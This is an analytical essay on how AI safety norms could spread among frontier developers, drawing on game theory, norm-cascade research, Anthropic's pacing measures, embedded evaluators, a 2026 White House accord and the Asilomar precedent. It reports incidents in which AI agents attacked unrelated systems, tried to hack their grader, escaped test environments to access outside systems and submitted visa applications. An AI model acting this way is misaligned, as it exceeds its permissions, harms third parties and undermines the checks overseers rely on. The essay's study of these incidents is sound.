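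Trust and distrust can both be self-reinforcing, since a company that visibly trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats now can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress would weaken that protection, because rivals might never get the chance to retaliate. The paper mostly assumes, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. Its authors do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can make it true.

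### Two companies, two games

Suppose companies A and B each choose between careful and hasty development. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is hasty** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that B is careful, as A sees it. Care gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and haste gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Care is at least as good only if 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. If A is 60% confident in B, care averages 2.4 and haste 2.6, so A rushes. B may reason the same way, in which case both get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

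Each of the other four factors lowers the trust that A needs. If the payoff were 5 for mutual care, 1 for a lone careful company, 2 for a lone hasty company, or 1 for mutual haste, any one of these changes would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. With more rivals, the threshold is harder to reach. If care benefits A only when all four of its rivals are careful, and A gives each an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the 2/3 threshold.

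If being first brings in most of the customers, the payoff of a lone hasty company might rise from 3 to 5. If B is careful, A then gets 5 from haste and 4 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 2 from haste and 0 from care. Haste is therefore A's better choice, however much A trusts B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Bicchieri's example earlier.

If a company that rushes while the other is careful faces a penalty of 2, its payoff falls back to 3, which restores the first game. A penalty of only 1 would barely help, since A would then need to be certain that B would be careful. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or the departure of valued staff. It could also be the executives' dislike of breaking a norm, which is how Bicchieri's norm followers turn a dilemma into a coordination problem.

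A law can penalize haste even when every company is hasty, whereas criticism from competitors works only while some of them are careful. With a penalty of 2 on every hasty company, the payoff from mutual haste would be 0, and care would never be the worse choice.

Dialogue can solve the first game. If A and B can convince each other that they will be careful, neither has a reason to rush. In the second game, each would still do better by rushing, even if it were convinced that the other would be careful. Talking helps there only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs.

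### Which game are developers playing?

Executives' statements do little to answer this. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. But companies prefer mutual care to mutual haste in both games, so their executives would say this in either one. It would help more to know what each company would do if it were sure that the others would slow down.

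In a model by the economist Gan, three AI developers divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Gan concludes that they would speed up, because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of leading the market. An agreement on a slower pace would therefore not hold without enforcement.

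Gan's baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three developers race. If one slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to that pace, the risk would fall to 6%. One company's restraint thus achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would. The 75% is an input taken from a forecasting scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore illustrate how restraint by one company can fall short, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the real race is.

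Some philosophers and modellers reject the idea that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, rejects it partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race as well.

Experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants in a two-player race. In each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing "safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "unsafe". Choosing "unsafe" also earned more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a detectable difference to how often they chose "unsafe". Players were more likely to choose "unsafe" after their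 opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

These last patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the main hypotheses had failed. The participants risked only their own winnings and were not running companies. Still, the results fit Bicchieri's account of conditional followers and suggest that warning developers about the danger may influence them less than showing them that their rivals are being careful.

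### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic tried going first. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

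As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Neither measure depends on what competitors do.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced the estimate with its computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research. The estimate covers a delay to one training run while research continues. A six-week wait can have so little effect because researchers keep improving their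 methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, because six weeks may matter a great deal for sales but hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

The 14-day wait could do more. If Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was automating AI research, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks before AI can fully automate that research, and about four weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found a 37-day delay to superintelligence. During each wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

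A stricter rule would have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, estimate that capping the share of computing power spent on advancing capabilities at 15% would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. All these figures depend on one group's model, and the group favours a much greater slowdown than Amodei does. The exact number of days is very uncertain, but small errors can't explain the gap between a few days and a year. The estimates for Anthropic's measures may even be too high, because a delay at one company postpones the danger only if no competitor reaches an intelligence explosion first.

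*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticized the plan, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have reached a point in its normal cycle where it needed its computers for other stages of training. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

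Defenders of the measures give reasons for them that don't depend on how many days they add. Better security for the weights is worth having even if the next model arrives on the same date. Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, thinks it is useful to practise the waiting period before it has to work under pressure. Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed legislation, and hopes that other companies will follow a visible example of good practice.

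Another defence of Anthropic is that stopping alone would make the world less safe. One commenter on the post supposed that things would go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic led and 60% if a competitor did. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but any company that considers itself the most responsible can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Anthropic's measures can help by raising its competitors' estimate of *p*. If they were 60% confident that Anthropic would be careful and are now 70% confident, care becomes their better choice in the first game, but the change makes no difference in the second. The measures also probably don't raise *p* by much. A company that meant to race could wait 14 days without losing much, so the wait is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its lead.

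OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers commit not to train models beyond a certain level until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The level would be measured partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this good but weaker than other proposals, partly because a developer could game the measure.

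## How does one company's practice become the industry's?

Other developers don't have to copy Anthropic's delays, but a norm could start if they did and then came to expect such delays of one another. Political scientists' research on how rules spread among states and sociologists' research on how behaviour spreads through crowds help explain why only some examples catch on.

### The life cycle of a norm

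The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink. They divide the life of a norm into three stages and argue that people act for different reasons in each.

| Stage | Who acts | Main motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | "Norm entrepreneurs", who campaign for a new rule | Altruism, empathy, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
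| Cascade | States, international organizations, networks of campaigners | Legitimacy, reputation, esteem | Imitation, and pressure on those who hold out |
| Internalization | Lawyers, professions, officials | Conformity | Habit and institutions |

At first, a few people argue for a rule that most others find strange. Henry Dunant, a founder of the Red Cross, had to persuade military commanders to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. If the campaigners win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which other states adopt it largely because so many already have. Eventually people take it for granted, as they now do with women's right to vote. Many proposed norms never reach the tipping point.

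Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Which states adopt the norm also matters, because it cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states.

A third of the five leading US developers would be about two companies. Getting every critical developer to adopt the norm is harder, because nearly every frontier developer is critical. A country that stops laying mines saves lives whatever its neighbours do, and a developer that becomes careful also removes some danger, but one careless rival could still cause a disaster that affects everyone.

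During a cascade, a company can adopt a practice for its reputation without believing it works. Norms can spread quickly this way, but a company with that motive has little reason to carry out the parts that outsiders can't see.

### Ten companies and their thresholds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a more exact account of tipping points. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on the person's circumstances as well as their values.

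Suppose ten companies are deciding whether to give outside evaluators access. Each has a threshold, the number of other companies that must adopt the practice before it will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9, one company at each. The company with threshold 0 adopts the practice whatever the others do. That is enough for the company with threshold 1, those two are enough for the company with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted it.

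If the company with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first company would still adopt the practice, but no other company would be willing to go second, so the practice would spread no further. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

To see why, let *F*(*k*) be the number of companies with a threshold of *k* or less. If *k* companies have adopted the practice, *F*(*k*) are willing to follow it. Adoption spreads while *F*(*k*) is larger than *k* and stops when the two are equal.

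| Companies that have adopted (*k*) | *F*(*k*) with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | *F*(*k*) with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the second industry, adoption stops at one company, but it would also be stable at ten, since each company would then see nine others following the practice. Persuading a single company with threshold 2 to move early would bring in all the rest, but an observer who saw only one careful company might wrongly conclude that the other nine didn't care about safety. This is Bicchieri's point about norms that exist but that nobody follows, extended to companies that differ in how much reassurance they need.

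In the model, companies can see how many others have adopted the practice, and they give each one equal weight. In AI, however, security and internal testing are largely private, and OpenAI probably watches Anthropic more closely than it watches a small start-up. A second adopter may therefore influence the other companies as much as several less prominent ones would, if they can all see that it has adopted the practice and consider it a serious competitor.

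### How large must a committed minority be?

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested tipping points in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and ran ten separate groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners a photograph of a face, and each partner suggested a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only what their partners had chosen, yet each group settled on a single name.

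The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name and who made up between 15% and 35% of a group, depending on the trial. The old name survived when confederates were less than about 25% of the group, but most of the group switched to the new name when they reached that level. In a group of 20, one more confederate raises the share from 20% to 25%.

A simple model can explain how a quarter of a group converts the rest. Suppose each person remembers only their last three partners and uses the name that most of them used. If 25% of people always use the new name, the chance that at least two of three partners used it is about 16%. Roughly a sixth of the others therefore switch, which makes the new name more common and leads more people to switch. With memories this short, a committed minority of just over a ninth would eventually win over a large group. The minority has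 to be larger when people have longer memories, so the 25% threshold is not fixed, and the researchers expected it to vary between settings.

Applying the result to AI companies requires even more caution. The names were arbitrary and everyone wanted to match, which resembles the first of the two games described earlier, in which a company prefers to be careful if its rival is, but not the second, in which it gains most by rushing. The confederates also lost nothing by persisting, whereas a company that keeps to an unpopular practice may lose sales every month. The experiment is good evidence that a convention can tip suddenly, but it is little help in estimating how many developers would have to act first.

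### The race to the top

Dario Amodei calls his theory of how careful practices spread the "race to the top". As he explains it, a company shows by example that a careful practice is workable and uses market forces to draw other companies into adopting it. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's most specific example concerns recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Published research spreads more directly, because a rival can use a safety technique without inventing it.

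Losing good researchers is a penalty for haste, like those in the earlier games. But recruits can penalize only what they can see. They know whether a company publishes safety reports, and they may hear from friends how it treats its safety staff, but they probably don't know how well it protects its model weights. Under this theory, visible practices should spread faster than hidden ones, even when the hidden ones matter more.

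Amodei has an interest in the conclusion his account of these conversations supports, since the theory is a large part of Anthropic's justification for building frontier models at all. He also says the effects often happen implicitly, without central direction, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That order is consistent with imitation, but governments were also pushing for such frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and several produced theirs only after the summit. METR had also promoted the idea to the whole industry. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of the spread was due to Anthropic rather than METR or the governments, although having a working example probably made it easier for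 governments to ask for more.

Imitation can also lower standards, because a company that watches its rivals closely enough to copy their precautions can also notice when they drop them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Amodei also acknowledges that, although the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, a leading company speeds up the whole field. Anthropic could thus get its rivals to take better precautions while leaving them less time to do so. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if it has, this shows that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for its principles, but it does not show whether competitors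 then changed their conduct.

### The incident and the essay

Embedded evaluators are a good test of the theory, because a version of the idea went from one company's promise to a pledge by six companies in about two weeks.

The idea became more urgent after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

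Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Testing incidents have not been limited to one company. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

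In his mid-September essay, he gave a second reason for concern, that AI had begun to speed up AI development. He proposed three steps. First, developers would give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where coordination might be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He called the aim "pacing", meaning progress slow enough for safety work to keep up, and hoped it might gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

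Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers to come. Today's models can do both, so extra time to study them is useful.

Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps without anyone else's agreement, and it promised to do so at once. Amodei also asked governments to require other frontier companies to take the same step, in case they did not follow Anthropic's example voluntarily.

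Evaluators who can watch training and talk to staff can check whether a company is slowing down as it claims. If rivals believe the evaluators, they have less reason to rush.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk "responded favorably" to the essay. But a competitor can approve of a proposal much more easily than it can open its offices to outsiders. The more useful evidence is what Anthropic's evaluators were able to do and what the other companies agreed to in writing.

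### What evaluators did at Anthropic

When Anthropic adopted embedded evaluation, there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the consulting firm Accenture as a first partner. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

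In October a six-member team from METR followed, with Anthropic equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

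The arrangement soon produced a public disagreement. On 5 November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its assessment of what Anthropic had written in August about the risks of automated AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its willingness to publish this suggests that METR was not merely endorsing the company's conclusions.

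Readers could not check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is reasonable for anyone worried about a race, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR was free to share its main conclusions on risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing. The public therefore learned that two well-informed groups disagreed, but not enough to decide which was right.

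### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, whose text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from its four "layers of controls and audits":

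1. Companies will "implement robust internal controls" that track what their models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. They will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
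3. They will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same things from outside.
4. They will designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The full agency report in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes no penalty for a company that does none of this.

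The accord does not define what makes a control "robust", how much money an auditor may take from the company and still be "independent", or how much an auditor must be allowed to see. The phrase "operating as intended" causes a more serious problem, because an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as the company intended. For example, if a company decides that its monitor should catch half of all attempts to break out of a test environment, a monitor that does so is operating as intended even though half of the attempts still succeed.

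The third layer is also weaker than what Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. Under his proposal, evaluators would work inside the company continuously, watch training and report incidents. But a signatory could satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm for a few weeks a year and sending the results to its own board.

It isn't clear how much of the accord resulted from Anthropic's example. The president had invited the companies, and the ban on unintended hacking closely matches the recent incidents. Banks organize their controls in similar layers, and auditing is much older than embedded evaluation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the same day, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety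 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI therefore had reasons to sign that were unrelated to losing recruits to Anthropic.

Signing together in public may have mattered as much as what the companies agreed to. In Granovetter's model, companies wait to see how many others have acted before acting themselves. Six companies that sign together don't have to wait, and even one that would never have gone second can join with the other five. A public ceremony also creates common knowledge, meaning that each company knows what the others have promised, knows that they know it has promised the same, and so on. This solves the problem of finding a second company to make the promise, but the companies still have to keep it one by one and largely in private, so each may wait to see what the others do.

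### From a promise to dates

The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, took up the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period (ending around 12 February 2027) to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

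*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no new rules to enforce and discussed none at its first meeting. But its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of hacks, breaches and similar problems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps to run its working group on the accord. Anthropic, which had set the example, was the first company that had to explain itself to the task force, after one of its test models submitted visa applications.

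On 3 December the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
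| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to test. In January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why. Bicchieri's conditional followers need this kind of information about one another. But the pledges are still voluntary, and they include deadlines for appointing auditors but not for completing audits. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meetings. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

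The practice has therefore spread quickly in name but become weaker. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, outside evaluation looks like a norm at the start of a cascade, when companies sign partly to protect their standing with the government and the public. Amodei's theory would gain support if OpenAI, Google and the others went beyond the accord and gave evaluators access like METR's without being legally required to. If they hired auditors with narrow duties instead, the more natural explanation would be that they did only what the White House asked.

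### Should the leaders write the rules?

Some critics object to the whole process because the companies that will have to follow the norms are also writing them. Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's view, every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic will revise the proposals if they get in its way. The government would make all companies adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already has.

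A practice usually does cost its pioneer less than it costs the companies that follow. If a team of ten evaluators cost $4 million a year, a company worth more than a trillion dollars would hardly notice, but a start-up with twenty employees might not survive. The practice may still be a good one, since a rule can protect both the public and its author's market share, but the unequal burden is a reason to have someone else decide which companies the rule covers and how demanding it is. This criticism applies more to the accord than to the essay, because under the accord the companies would set the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei also wants legislation.

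Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator working alongside Anthropic's staff earns a fifth of that for similar work, he expects the evaluator to apply for a job there eventually. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money comes from the same investors who want the company to succeed. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal.

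METR's November review is some evidence against the prediction that companies will capture their evaluators, but it came only weeks after the team began work, and no release or large sum of money depended on it. The pressure Karpf describes would build up over years. The review also supports part of his argument, because Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and METR could not overrule it.

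Supporters of the accord see its voluntary character as an advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, was more reserved in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

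There is a good case for starting with a voluntary standard, because nobody yet knows what an embedded evaluator should have access to. A law written in September 2026 might have made a guess permanent when the first few months of practice would have corrected it. Companies can change a voluntary standard at their next meeting, but that also means they can weaken it when it becomes expensive. They could still experiment with methods if the standard set a minimum level of access and a consequence for refusing it.

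Amodei signed the same document as the others and told reporters it was only "a start". The accord is consistent with both his reading and Sacks's, because its signatories accepted that legislators or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the steps binding. They did not agree on what would show it was time to do so, such as a missed deadline or a company ignoring an auditor's warning.

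## What does dialogue between governments, companies and scientists achieve?

The White House accord covers six American companies. A norm for the whole industry would also have to include Chinese developers, regulators in many countries and the scientists who advise them. These groups often have little reason to believe what the others publish. Since 2023 they have met at government summits, at closed conferences of scientists and, in September 2026, at a Scottish country house as guests of King Charles.

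Meetings between governments, companies and scientists nearly always produce a document. It is harder to find out whether they change how anyone develops AI. Two earlier cases, one on genetic engineering and one on nuclear weapons, suggest what to look for.

### What talks can do that texts cannot

People in different countries may use the same word for different things. In Chinese, for instance, *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise of AI safety can sound like a promise to protect the state. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends that experts write joint glossaries, which seem to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security.

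Talks can also reveal what the other side would accept. Guest and colleagues retell a case from Peter Jones, an experienced organizer of unofficial diplomacy. Two groups were deadlocked because each saw its own politics as messy and the other's as orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Neither group could have learned it from official statements, which usually hide internal disputes.

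A third benefit is common knowledge. In the first of the two games described earlier, company A chooses care only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will be careful. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would be careful if B trusted A and, independently, an 80% chance that B does trust A. B will be careful only if both are true, which has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8), so A rushes. If the two companies meet and A becomes certain that B trusts it, A's confidence that B will be careful rises to 80%, and A chooses care. Two private reports would not necessarily achieve this, since A might not know whether B had read or believed its report.

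Governments that want a rule on a technical subject need someone to write it, and experts who have already argued over the wording can save them months of work, as they did after the Asilomar conference of 1975.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who attends. In official dialogue, or track 1, people speak for their governments and can commit them, as when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In track 2 dialogue, experts from different countries speak only for themselves. They can explore an idea without anyone treating it as a concession, but they can't commit their governments to anything. In track 1.5 dialogue, officials attend informally alongside outside experts.

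Guest and colleagues wrote mainly for organizers of track 2 talks between American and Chinese technical experts. They recommend that organizers:

- take money only from funders whom neither side regards as partisan, and meet somewhere neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland;
- treat the talks as joint research rather than negotiation, and include technical questions, which are more likely to have right answers;
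- let participants repeat what they heard, but not who said it;
- make clear how little influence some participants have over their employers, so that nobody feels betrayed when a company acts against the views of the person who attended;
- invite people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers;
- hand a deadlocked question to a small group with something in common (Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, might get further than their full delegations);
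- consider publishing a summary, so that people in each country know that experts in the other are worried too.

Talks can also backfire. Some people who hear that AI could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe become more eager to build it first, and Guest and colleagues report seeing this repeatedly. They advise organizers to keep the discussion on accidents and away from military uses. Participants can also lose influence at home if colleagues think they are helping a rival or conducting their own foreign policy.

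This advice is sensible, but in 2023 nobody had tested much of it on AI. It came from three earlier series of meetings, the authors' own experience and handbooks mostly about violent conflict. The authors also had reason to favour such talks. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by the Berkeley-based research centre CHAI, lists Heide as the press contact for talks that had just taken place.

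### The Asilomar conference

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working on ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and persuaded Berg to hold off. By 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied it.

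In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered two types of experiment: giving bacteria a resistance they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The letter also asked for an international conference on the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists probably found it easier to comply because the letter named specific experiments and they could expect the conference to reconsider the ban.

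The conference met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and others the session chairs chose. They did not ask governments to send representatives.

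Working groups had drafted proposals before anyone arrived. The organizers combined the conclusions into a single statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

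| Risk | Example | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, if no special danger is apparent | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
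| High | Making organisms that could severely harm people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on exit, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference also agreed to defer a few experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Frontier safety frameworks have much the same structure.

### How the Asilomar statement became a rule

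The statement was not binding on its own. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, used the recommendations to write detailed guidelines, which it issued in mid-1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from a laboratory that violated its guidelines, so Congress never had to pass a law. The agency relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the danger was small, but institutions with NIH funding still have to follow them. Of the meetings discussed here, Asilomar most clearly led from a text to a change in conduct, in large part because a funder had power over the researchers. AI has no equivalent funder, because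 frontier developers pay for their own research.

Companies are the more relevant precedent for AI because they did not depend on NIH grants. They complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), but *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that many around Boston, where the industry became most concentrated, also had to obey local law.

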